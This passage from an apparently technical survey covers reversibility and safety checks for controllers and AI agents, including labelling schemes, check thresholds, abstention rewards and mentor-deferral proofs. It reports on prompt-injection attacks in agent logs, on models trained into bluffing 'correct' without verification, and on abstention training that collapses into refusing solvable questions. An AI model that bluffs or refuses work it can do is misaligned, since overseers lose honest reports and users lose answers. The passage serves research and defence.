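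2. The robot requests help. While it waits, it may act at random to collect more examples of irreversible states.
3. A person labels the states since the last reset and then resets the scene. Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can check the middle state, then the middle of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. A sequence of 1,000 states takes about 10 answers.
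4. The software retrains the classifier and assigns a very low value to any action that leads to an irreversible state. If ordinary rewards range from 0 to 1, the penalty reward is −0.1 and γ is 0.99, that value is −0.1 / 0.01, or −10.

In a simulated maze, 3,260 human answers were enough to label 200,000 states. PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets in two simulated robot-arm tasks, about one every 25,000 steps. Xie and colleagues also tested the reward penalty of Grinsztajn and colleagues with a similar rule for requesting help, and this combination needed many more resets. Human labels therefore seem worth collecting when people can provide a few thousand of them.

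Like MICE, PAINT learns about dangerous states by entering them. This is acceptable when a person can undo the result, for example by putting a mug back on the table, but not when the action destroys a compressor.

### Undoing a bad step

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) combines a reversibility score with rollback, which returns the system to its previous state. After each action, the software checks whether the previous state recurs within K steps, recording 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The action's score is the running average of these results. The lower the score, the more the software subtracts from the reward.

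The software rolls back a step when its learning target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, is much worse than expected. Values were negative in the experiments, and the software rolled back any step whose target was below three times the current estimate. If the estimate was −10, it would roll back a step with a target of −100 but not one with a target of −20.

The researchers tested this in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to avoid falling off a cliff. In the other, a taxi lost points for picking up or dropping off its passenger in the wrong place. The table gives averages per episode.

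| Method | Cliff: return | Falls | Taxi: return | Illegal actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.21 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility score only | −427.5 | 2.38 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

The full method reduced falls by 99.8 percent and illegal actions by 99.9 percent, but rollback accounts for the entire gain, because the score alone did slightly worse than ordinary learning. In the taxi task, the full method used 111.5 rollbacks per episode, about as many as the ordinary agent's illegal actions. This suggests the agent kept attempting illegal actions and the software kept undoing them.

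Rollback also depends on the system being able to return to its previous state on command, which is what a designer most needs to establish. Simulators and some databases can do this, but a cooling plant cannot. For physical equipment, the result is mainly a reason to try risky actions in a simulator first.

### Penalising lost options

A label of "irreversible" treats the loss of one compressor like the loss of the whole plant. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* proposes a penalty that grows with the number of states the controller can no longer reach:

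penalty = average over all states x of max [ R(baseline state, x) − R(present state, x), 0 ]

Here R is 1 if the controller can get from one state to the other and 0 if it can't. The baseline state is the one that would have resulted from doing nothing.

Suppose the plant has three states: fully running, partly shut down and completely shut down. The controller can shut equipment down but cannot restart it, and the plant would keep running if the controller did nothing.

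| Present state | Can reach "running" | Can reach "partly shut" | Can reach "completely shut" | Unreachability penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly shut | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Completely shut | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The unreachability penalty depends only on whether the controller can return to the baseline state, so it is the same for a partial and a complete shutdown. An agent that has already incurred the full penalty has no reason to prevent further damage. Relative reachability doubles the penalty for the complete shutdown because that shutdown removes two options instead of one.

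Multiplying R by a discount for each step can also make the penalty account for time. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the controller can now restart equipment after a partial shutdown. The penalty for the partial shutdown is 0.03 if the restart takes one step, 0.22 if it takes ten, and 0.33 if it is impossible.

In one experiment, an agent had to push a box out of its way. It could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it somewhere it could still be moved. Neither choice allowed an exact return to the starting state, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. The agent pushed the box into the corner under the unreachability penalty but took the longer path under relative reachability.

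The choice of baseline state also matters. In another test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent penalised for departures from the starting state took the dish off the belt, because the customer would have eaten the sushi and that could not be undone. Penalising departures from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removed this incentive.

The researchers calculated reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than these grids. The average also gives every state equal weight, although losing the ability to cool an operating theatre matters more than losing one way to cool a corridor. The researchers suggest weighting the states, using weights that people would have to supply or the software would have to learn from their feedback.

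### Declared labels for software agents

Software agents usually act through tools, such as functions that send an email or change a database record. The designer can often read what a tool does and label it in advance as reversible or irreversible, so the agent does not have to learn this from accidents.

Zhai and colleagues label actions as idempotent (the action changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file), reversible, compensable or irreversible. They point out that once an agent takes an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, even a better planner cannot fully satisfy the user. The remedy is to change the tools or the order of work, such as by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

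They also define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. If eight of ten tools qualify, the ratio is 0.8. This is a rough guide to risk because it doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with a ratio of 0.8 could still spend most of its time sending emails, which can't be undone.

When a user changes a request partway through a task, one algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and keeps all the work before it. In tests with simulated tools, it discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. Result quality was similar, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5.

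Waghmare and Sufi published a finer scale, Reversibility Classes, in November 2026:

| Class | What it means | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known action leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
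| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Never act without authorisation |

An action is classified by its most serious effect, and an unrecognised action counts as irreversible. The "hard to recover" class also covers all changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state. Taken literally, this would put a routine set-point change in the same class as a shutdown, so a plant would need its own version of the scale.

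*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), introduced a month earlier, instead scores how well an action can be undone. Before a tool runs, the software searches a hand-written list for a sequence of actions that would undo it. Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. Exact reversals score close to 1, compensations score lower the more they lose, and irreversible effects score 0. The sequence takes the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks the tool if that score is below 0.80 or no sequence exists. A sequence with steps scored 1, 0.99 and 0.855 therefore passes with 0.855, but adding an irreversible effect reduces its score to 0.

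Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks with six language models and three kinds of business. Average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18, but most models did worse on retail tasks, where POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have requested. With one of the stronger models, the retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

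The experiments do not show that the graded score is better than simple refusal. In one airline test, the researchers kept only the exact-reversal entries. The airline list had none, so the software blocked nearly every change, yet reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full scale. Reward also does not measure how much harm the software prevented.

### How reliable the declared labels are

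Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. Under this protocol, a tool can carry its own annotations, such as a note that it only reads data. The researchers converted these annotations into Reversibility Classes for the 481 tools where they could make a comparison. The resulting class differed from their own label for 118 tools, about a quarter. Under the annotations, an agent could have used 20 tools without approval when the researchers' labels required it, and would have needed approval for 41 tools when the labels did not require it.

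These differences do not show which label was right. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were more cautious and six were less cautious. The disagreement was greatest for tools that the registry called restorable, the class that allows an agent to make changes without asking. Sufi agreed with that label for one of 31 tools. The review was also not independent, because Sufi is an author of the paper and approved ratings that an AI system had proposed for 139 of the 148 tools.

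The researchers then applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of software agents. Some included attacks, in which someone had hidden malicious instructions in material the agent read. For 29 successful attacks, they could identify the action that carried out the attack. Their rules would have required approval for all 29, while a simple rule requiring approval for every change to data would have caught 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their rules would have required approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

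All 11 additional catches came from treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data. When the researchers treated these visits as ordinary reading, their rules also caught 18. The study replayed old records, so it could not show how people would have answered the requests or what the agents would have done next. Both rules would have triggered about 1.6 requests per harmless run, and the value of either rule depends on how carefully people answer.

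### When restoring a backup destroys someone else's work

Suppose an agent saves a copy of a maintenance schedule and then changes the first paragraph by mistake. An engineer later adds a warning about a faulty valve to the third paragraph. When the agent notices its mistake and restores the saved copy, it also deletes the engineer's warning.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this situation with four versions of a text file. Restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A safer rule restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the file alone. A three-way merge compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's when the two were in separate paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, the merge also left the file alone.

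Undoing an action can erase work that someone else did after it. In one database, an agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the agent then undid its action by deleting the table. The database matched its original state, but the other person's row was lost. A test of an undo action therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

### When reversible steps add up

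Opening a web page can be irreversible, because a web address can contain data. Suppose an agent reads a customer's private record, which changes nothing, and then opens a page whose address includes the customer's account number. The site's owner now has that number, and restoring a backup won't undo the disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi's session rule covers this case. Once an agent has read data, any action that could send data out counts as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list.

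Physical effects can accumulate too. Suppose the cooling plant has a tank of chilled water that refills by 10 percent each night. If the controller uses 10 percent, the tank recovers by the next morning. If it does this four times in a day, each draw passes when tested on its own, but the tank needs four nights to recover. A scale like POLAR's has the same weakness, because ten undo steps that each score 0.81 still score 0.81 together, although ten compensations take more work than one. The designer should measure how long it would take to return to the state at the start of the task, as well as to the state before the latest step.

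### A labelling procedure

A designer can combine these methods by treating every action as irreversible until there is evidence for a milder label:

1. List every action the controller can take, including the possible settings of each. Label effects and not names. Closing a browser tab, for example, lost unsaved text in some of Waghmare and Sufi's tests but not in others.
2. Mark every action as irreversible. Any action missing from the list, or with settings that the list does not cover, gets the same label.
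3. To lower a label, write down who would restore the state, with what means, by what deadline, and which measurements would confirm success. If any answer is missing, keep the label.
4. Ask whether anyone outside could see the result or act on it before the deadline. If so, a backup does not justify a lower label.
5. If the remedy only compensates for the change, state its maximum cost and who has agreed to bear it.
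6. Test the undo on a copy or in a simulator, including a case in which somebody else makes a later change. Lower the label only if the mistake disappears and the later change survives.
7. Limit the lower label to the conditions of the test. A database command that begins with "SELECT" usually just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something.
8. If the label depends on a saved copy, confirm before each action that the copy exists. If saving fails, treat the action as irreversible.
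9. Set limits on the total effect of repeated actions, and on combinations such as reading private data and then contacting an outside address.
10. Use learned estimates to raise labels but never to lower them, and repeat the tests whenever the tools, permissions or equipment change.

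## Setting the threshold for a check

Checking every irreversible action takes staff time and delays the sound ones. Whether a particular action should be checked depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm it could do, and how often the check would catch the mistake.

### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and d the chance that the check catches it. The check costs c and the delay costs w. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With a check, the operator always pays c + w, and a fraction 1 − d of the wrong actions still gets through, for an expected cost of c + w + p(1 − d)L. The check is worthwhile when this is less than pL, which simplifies to

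p × d × L > c + w

Suppose L is 500 and c + w is 2. If the check catches 90 percent of wrong actions, it is worth running when p is above 2 / (0.9 × 500), or about 0.4 percent. If it catches only 15 percent, the threshold rises to about 2.7 percent.

Checks can also block sound actions. If sound actions each gain 10 and the check blocks one in ten of them, each check of a sound action loses another 1 on average. This raises the first threshold from 0.44 to 0.67 percent.

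It takes about 670 past cases without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that an action's risk p is below the 0.44 percent threshold. Twenty past shutdowns without an accident show only that p is below about 14 percent. For an action with few records and a large possible loss, the rule therefore usually means checking every time, provided that the check is good.

### When the check is poor

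A poor check is worth running in fewer cases than a good one, because it prevents less harm. If p is 1 percent, the good check prevents an expected loss of 4.5 and the weak one prevents 0.75, but running either incurs a loss of 2, so only the good check is worthwhile. Skipping the weak check doesn't make the action safe, though. The rule only compares acting with a check to acting without one, and the controller can also fall back on the baseline.

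The table gives the expected gain over the baseline when a sound action gains 10, a wrong one loses 500 and the check blocks no sound actions.

| Chance the action is wrong | Act unchecked | Weak check (catches 15%) | Good check (catches 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9.0 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 5% | −15.5 | −13.8 | 5.0 |
| 20% | −92 | −79 | −4 |

If the good check is available, the controller should act unchecked when p is below 0.4 percent, use the check up to about 13 percent, and keep to the baseline above that. The weak check is never the best choice, because acting unchecked is better when p is below 2 percent and the baseline is better when p is higher.

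When a check is weak, the controller should therefore fall back on the baseline for risky actions until the designer finds a better check. Adding a second check helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Two such checks that each catch 60 percent of wrong actions would together catch 84 percent. The designer can also reduce L, for instance by letting the controller shut down only one unit at a time. These choices depend on measuring d, since a check that people assume is good may be weak.

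### The set-point change and the shutdown

In the cooling plant, action A, the reversible set-point change, has a 9 percent chance of being worse than the baseline if the errors are normal, and its average shortfall in those cases is 1.4. Even a good check reduces the expected loss by only 0.09 × 0.9 × 1.4, or about 0.1, so a check that costs 2 is not worthwhile.

For action B, the shutdown, the chance is 20 percent and the average shortfall is 6.7. The check prevents an expected loss of 1.2, which is also less than 2, so the uncertainty in the value estimates does not justify checking even the shutdown. The justification comes from losses that the estimates leave out, such as a compressor that nobody can repair. If a wrong shutdown causes a loss of 500 and p is 20 percent, the good check prevents an expected loss of 90.

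Even so, the controller should not go ahead with B just because it passes the check. The table shows that B is still worth 4 less than the baseline when p is 20 percent, and the check would have to catch more than 94 percent of wrong shutdowns for B to beat the baseline. However, 20 percent is the chance that B is worse than the baseline by any amount, and serious damage may be much rarer. If an engineer's inspection shows that the chance of damage is 5 percent, B with a good check is worth 5 more than the baseline.

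### The value of waiting

A check delays an irreversible choice to learn more about it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this kind of delay for irreversible land development, and Claude Henry published a related result the same year. As Rauchs and Willinger (1996) summarise Henry's result in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, a rational person who expects more information before making later choices will take a less irreversible position now. Participants' choices in the 1996 experiment strongly supported this result.

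Suppose committing now gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, so its expected reward is 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting reduces the reward by 1 and reveals which outcome would occur. The controller then commits only in the good case, so the expected reward from waiting is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

If waiting reveals nothing, the controller loses 1 and then faces the same gamble, so waiting is worth only 1 and committing now is better. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, likewise concludes that delay has no benefit if it cannot resolve the uncertainty.

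Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

value of waiting = average of the best choice made after learning − value of the best choice made now

Ignoring any loss from delay, the value of the information is 6 − 2 = 4 in the example, so waiting is worthwhile if the loss from delay is less than 4. This value is never negative, and it is positive only if the information could change the decision.

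The rule for checks is the same calculation with imperfect information. If waiting reveals a fraction d of the bad cases, it is worth 1 + 4d, which is more than 2 when d is above 0.25. The check rule gives the same threshold, since it requires 0.4 × d × 10 to be greater than 1.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, emphasise that irreversibility alone is not a reason to refuse an action. If the chance of success in the example were 0.95, committing now would be worth 9 and waiting 8.5. Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish information that arrives without the action from information that only the action can provide. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a site contains oil, which strengthens the case for some drilling. In the plant, an engineer can inspect a pump without shutting it down, so waiting for the inspection makes sense. If the only way to find out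 whether a unit will restart is to shut one down, waiting won't help, and a trial on the least important unit may be the best choice.

Waiting can also cause irreversible damage. In the OECD chapter's example of global warming, postponing a decision may avoid unrecoverable spending but also allows permanent damage to build up. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) shows that a large enough penalty for waiting outweighs the value of the information and favours acting now. In the plant, a failing bearing could wreck a compressor while a shutdown request waits for approval. That loss belongs in w, and in an emergency it can exceed everything the check might save.

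### Teaching a threshold through reward

Designers can also try to teach a controller to hold back by rewarding it for doing so. Most of the experiments use language models, with "I don't know" as the cautious action. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and abstaining earns r. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns an average of 2q − 1. This is more than r when

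q > (1 + r) / 2

An r of 0 therefore gives a threshold of 50 percent, and an r of 0.3 gives 65 percent. Another version assigns a reward of 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at λ / (1 + λ). *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which give thresholds of 50 and 99 percent. For a shutdown that gains 10 or loses 500, λ is 50 and the threshold is 98 percent, which matches the 2 percent limit on unchecked action.

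In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with different values of r on medical questions with four possible answers and an "I don't know" option. Before training, when the models had to answer, Granite (2 billion parameters) was right about 47 percent of the time and Qwen (4 billion) about 68 percent.

| r | Threshold | Granite: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: right | Wrong | Abstained |
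|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% | 51% | 0% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% | 46% | 7% | 60% | 33% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10% | 41% |

The rule predicts the lack of abstention at r = −0.5, because a blind guess among four answers is right 25 percent of the time. At r = 0.3, a model that followed the threshold would still answer the questions it was at least 65 percent sure of, but Granite answered none, which is a failure of training. Qwen made far fewer errors at this setting, but it also gave fewer right answers. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

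Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics questions before training, so it could not learn that abstaining would raise its reward. Reinforcement learning with r = −0.25 left its abstention rate at 0 percent. After the researchers first trained it to abstain on questions it had answered wrongly, reinforcement learning with the same reward led it to abstain on 81 percent of questions and answer only 9 percent correctly.

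*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of collapse. If a model answers with probability s, the size of an update to its tendency to answer is proportional to s(1 − s). This factor is about 0.11 when the model answers 88 percent of questions and 0.01 when it answers 1 percent. An anchor to the original policy weakens by the same factor, so it can't prevent the collapse. The average reward rises towards zero as the model stops making errors, so the training curve appears to show progress.

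The proof uses a simplified model of how the system decides whether to answer, and requires that answering every question would score worse than abstaining. Granite met this condition at r = 0 and r = 0.3, where the threshold was above its average accuracy, and it abstained most at those settings. Jha and colleagues did not test this explanation, but Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Within ten updates, the model was refusing questions it could still solve.

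The training algorithm can also change the threshold. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and often divides their scores by the spread within the group. If all but one of the samples abstain, the remaining answer then gets a score of the same size whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 100. The effective threshold is therefore 50 percent, even if the designer chose a λ of 4.5 to set it at 82 percent.

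*TIAR* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate on each question, from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. If the reward is 1 − 2q, where q is the success rate, abstaining is still better than answering only when q is below 50 percent. Varying the reward this way changes how strongly training favours each choice, but not the threshold. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that simply adding a moderate reward for a safe fallback makes training brittle. They report that their method produces selective fallback while largely preserving the model's abilities.

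Training can also reward a model for gathering more evidence. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent looks for an object under four cups. After it has lifted two, the object could be under either of the others. Lifting another cup earns close to zero, while guessing earns about −7 even if the guess is right.

Across three sets of tasks, untrained models committed to an answer on 3 to 68 percent of turns when the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several possible answers. After training, the rate was 0.1 to 2.2 percent. The method needs a simulator that can calculate which answers are still consistent with the evidence, so it is better suited to training than to use in a real plant.

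### When training teaches a model to bluff

A reward can also favor an unsupported claim over an honest attempt. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a computer program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that made the program fail, which a test could confirm. It could also answer "correct" and receive a reward without any check, so it could bluff by giving that answer for a buggy program.

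In the paper's notation, a bluff pays b, a confirmed bug pays r, and p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. (Here p is a success rate, not the chance of error.) An honest attempt earns pr on average, so it pays better than a bluff when

r / b > 1 / p

With a success rate of 0.77, a confirmed bug must pay at least 1.3 times as much as an unsupported "correct".

The researchers tested this most thoroughly with logic puzzles, in which a 3-billion-parameter model decided whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. The model received a reward of b for claiming without proof that the conclusion followed, and r for a verified demonstration that it did not. The model had a success rate of 0.77 and gave the honest verdict on 99 percent of the relevant puzzles before this training.

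| pr/b | Runs | Lowest honesty measured | Honesty at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 6–48% | 68–85% |
| 1.07 | 2 | 84–93% | 94–96% |
| 3.00 | 1 | 99% | 100% |

The two code models also learned to bluff at a pr/b of 0.95. One recognised 66 percent of buggy programs before this training and none after 20 updates. In the puzzle runs that collapsed, the model stopped reporting the difference between the two kinds of puzzle, but a simple classifier fitted before training to its internal activations could still largely separate them.

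The "race" in the title refers to the recoveries at 0.95. Training raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.86, which brought pr/b above 1 before honest attempts had disappeared. In a control experiment, the reward for an honest verdict was random, with the same initial average. All four control runs ended at 1 percent honesty or less, so the recovery depended on rewarding better attempts.

Across seven combinations of task and model, no run that started above the threshold ended in collapse, but some runs just above it fell sharply at first. In those runs, learning to label sound programs "correct" initially made the models give buggy programs the same label. At a pr/b of 1.25, one code model's recognition of bugs fell to zero and had recovered only to 39 percent after 100 updates. Rewarding bug detection too heavily also caused errors. At a pr/b of 3, the two models labeled only 45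 and 52 percent of sound programs "correct", down from 80 and 74 percent. At a pr/b of 2, both percentages stayed close to their original levels.

Bottman and Oblomkov therefore recommend starting with a high reward for verified honesty and reducing it after the success rate has risen. On harder puzzles, three runs that began from a model trained this way stayed at least 67 percent honest. Three runs that used the lower reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent, then recovered to between 20 and 47 percent.

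The same comparison applies to abstention, where answering "I don't know" earns the guaranteed payoff. A model that solved 70 percent of its school mathematics problems was predicted to switch from answering to abstaining at a penalty of 2.34 per wrong answer. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99 percent of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At a quarter of that penalty, it abstained on 1 to 3 percent.

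The models were small and many of the results come from a single run, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. For a plant controller, the unsupported claim would be "no hazard found". If the controller can demonstrate a real hazard in only 20 percent of its attempts, the reward for a confirmed hazard must be more than five times the reward for "no hazard found", or training will favour reporting no hazard.

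### Applying the threshold outside the model

Stating the threshold in a language model's instructions is not a reliable substitute for a gate. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of four small open models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. The models responded to the wording of the instructions rather than to the threshold. At a threshold of 75 percent, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points.

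In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models scored 0.04.

Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only when the system is in use. The training reward resembles the calibration reward that Damani and colleagues used. Because the model always reports an answer and its confidence, it cannot learn to stop answering altogether, and the designer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

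The reported confidence still has to be accurate for the actions in question. Moon applied an external threshold to confidence figures that had been corrected using known answers. When those answers came from the same test questions, the external threshold clearly outperformed the "I abstain" instruction at 50 percent, but its advantage was uncertain at 75 percent. When they came from a different set of trivia questions, it did worse than the instruction at 75 percent. If a plant has too few shutdown records to make this correction, its gate should therefore hold every shutdown for a check.

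## What can be proved about agents that ask for help

Suppose a controller has two actions that nobody has tried. At every later step, one leads to high reward and the other to low reward, but nothing in the controller's data tells them apart. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Because of this problem, most proofs about learning in dangerous environments give the agent a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can make a decision on its behalf.

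### Why no learner can solve it alone

Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the run lasts a million steps. A learner that picks the first action with probability p has an expected loss of p million if that action leads to Hell, and (1 − p) million if the other one does. For any p, at least one of these losses is half a million or more. Learning doesn't help, because the learner can only find out which action leads to Hell by taking one of them, and that choice is permanent.

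Theorists usually look for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In Heaven or Hell, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. Most proofs of sublinear regret avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that somebody resets it from time to time. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its present state, so an agent already in Hell counts as optimal. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

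A safe test may reveal too little. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, gives the example of a device that is either healthy or worn. Each command u earns a reward of u, but in a worn device it also uses up u² units of a fixed thermal margin. A healthy device has no such limit. A sensor gives a reading proportional to the command, plus noise, if the device is worn, and only noise if it is healthy. Until the controller has ruled out wear, it must keep the total of u² within the margin, and that total also limits how much the readings can reveal.

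With a margin of 10 and a noise variance of 1, the controller can collect at most 5 nats of evidence, measured by KL divergence, however long it runs. To go beyond the margin with a risk of at most 1/T² over T steps, it needs about 2 ln T nats, which is 9 for a hundred steps and 28 for a million. Every safe controller therefore gives up a fixed fraction of the reward available from a healthy device. The result changes if the safe experiment is informative and repeatable, as in a braking example where the experiment is to brake as hard as possible. Regret then grows only as √(T log T), or about 3,700 over a million steps if constants are ignored.

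### Exploring until something breaks

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that explore enough to become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. "Optimal" here means only that expected reward approaches the best still available from wherever the agent has ended up. Even so, they proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or reach a point where it can no longer cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent able to act freely in the real world would normally have some way to do so.

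The proof rests on the fact that ten disappointing attempts at something never rule out success on the eleventh. Some computable environment agrees with everything the agent has seen so far and pays the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. To be optimal in that environment, the agent has to make the attempt, and the same argument then applies to the twelfth. It therefore repeats every sequence of actions without end, for as long as the opportunity recurs. If one sequence carries a 1 percent risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7 percent. (The proof assumes that the true environment does not already offer near-maximal reward forever.)

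This theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee of optimality. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 percent chance that it will always give 0. At first, trying the second action once, and keeping to it if it gives 1, is worth 0.59, so a Bayesian agent should explore. If the action still gives 0 at step 100, the probability that it always will is 99 percent, and another trial is no longer worth the lost reward. The agent then stops exploring and may never find a better policy.

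Cohen and colleagues also designed Mentee, an agent that explores only by deferring to a mentor. It defers more often when it expects to learn more. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. But when Mentee acts by itself, it maximises its average expected reward, so it can still try something unprecedented that looks good.

### Assuming the worst of many models

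Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, added a humility parameter to an agent of this kind. The parameter is a share of the agent's belief, between 0 and 1. The paper writes it as β, but it does not multiply an uncertainty, so it appears here as c. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each world-model, a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions and produces rewards.
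2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds c.
3. For each possible policy, it finds the lowest expected future reward under any model in that set. It selects the policy for which this worst case is best, and calls the result the pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
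5. It defers if the mentor's figure exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Suppose the cooling plant's controller has three models of what happens after a shutdown, with values on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first (90 percent probability), the equipment restarts normally and the shutdown is worth 0.9. In the second (7 percent), the restart is slow and the shutdown is worth 0.7. In the third (3 percent), the compressor fails and all later rewards are 0. Leaving the plant alone is worth 0.6 in every model.

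| c | Models in the set | Worst case for the shutdown | Worst case for no change | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | First | 0.9 | 0.6 | Shutdown |
| 0.95 | First and second | 0.7 | 0.6 | Shutdown |
| 0.98 | All three | 0 | 0.6 | No change |

The average value of the shutdown is 0.86, so an ordinary agent would go ahead. With c at 0.98, the pessimistic agent would leave the plant alone or defer. If the mentor's value is 0.9 under the models it draws in step 4, the gap is 0.3. With a random amount spread evenly between 0 and 2, it would defer 15 percent of the time.

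Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, there is a model that matches the true environment exactly until the event occurs and gives a reward of 0 forever after. Before the event, this model fits the data as well as the true one, so its probability remains a fixed fraction f of the true model's. If c is high enough, this model is always in the set, so every action that would cause the event has a worst case of 0, and the agent does something else or defers.

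The designer doesn't need to describe the event, or even think of it. A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The designer does need a limit on the computation needed to recognise the event, because the agent's models must include the copy that detects it.

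If w is the initial probability of the true model, the chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

(1 − c) / (f × w)

With w = 0.01 and f = 0.001, keeping this chance below 1 percent requires a c of 0.9999999. Even a c of 0.95 gives a bound of 5,000, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Having the mentor make the decisions for a long period would raise the true model's probability before the agent starts to act. With w at 0.9, a c of about 0.99999 would be enough.

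The agent may do little by itself at a level of pessimism that makes it safe. The forum post acknowledges that the agent's usefulness at that level is unclear, and Rohin Shah's comment below the post adds that the agent might always defer. The theorem that deferral dies out doesn't settle this, because it gives no time by which that happens.

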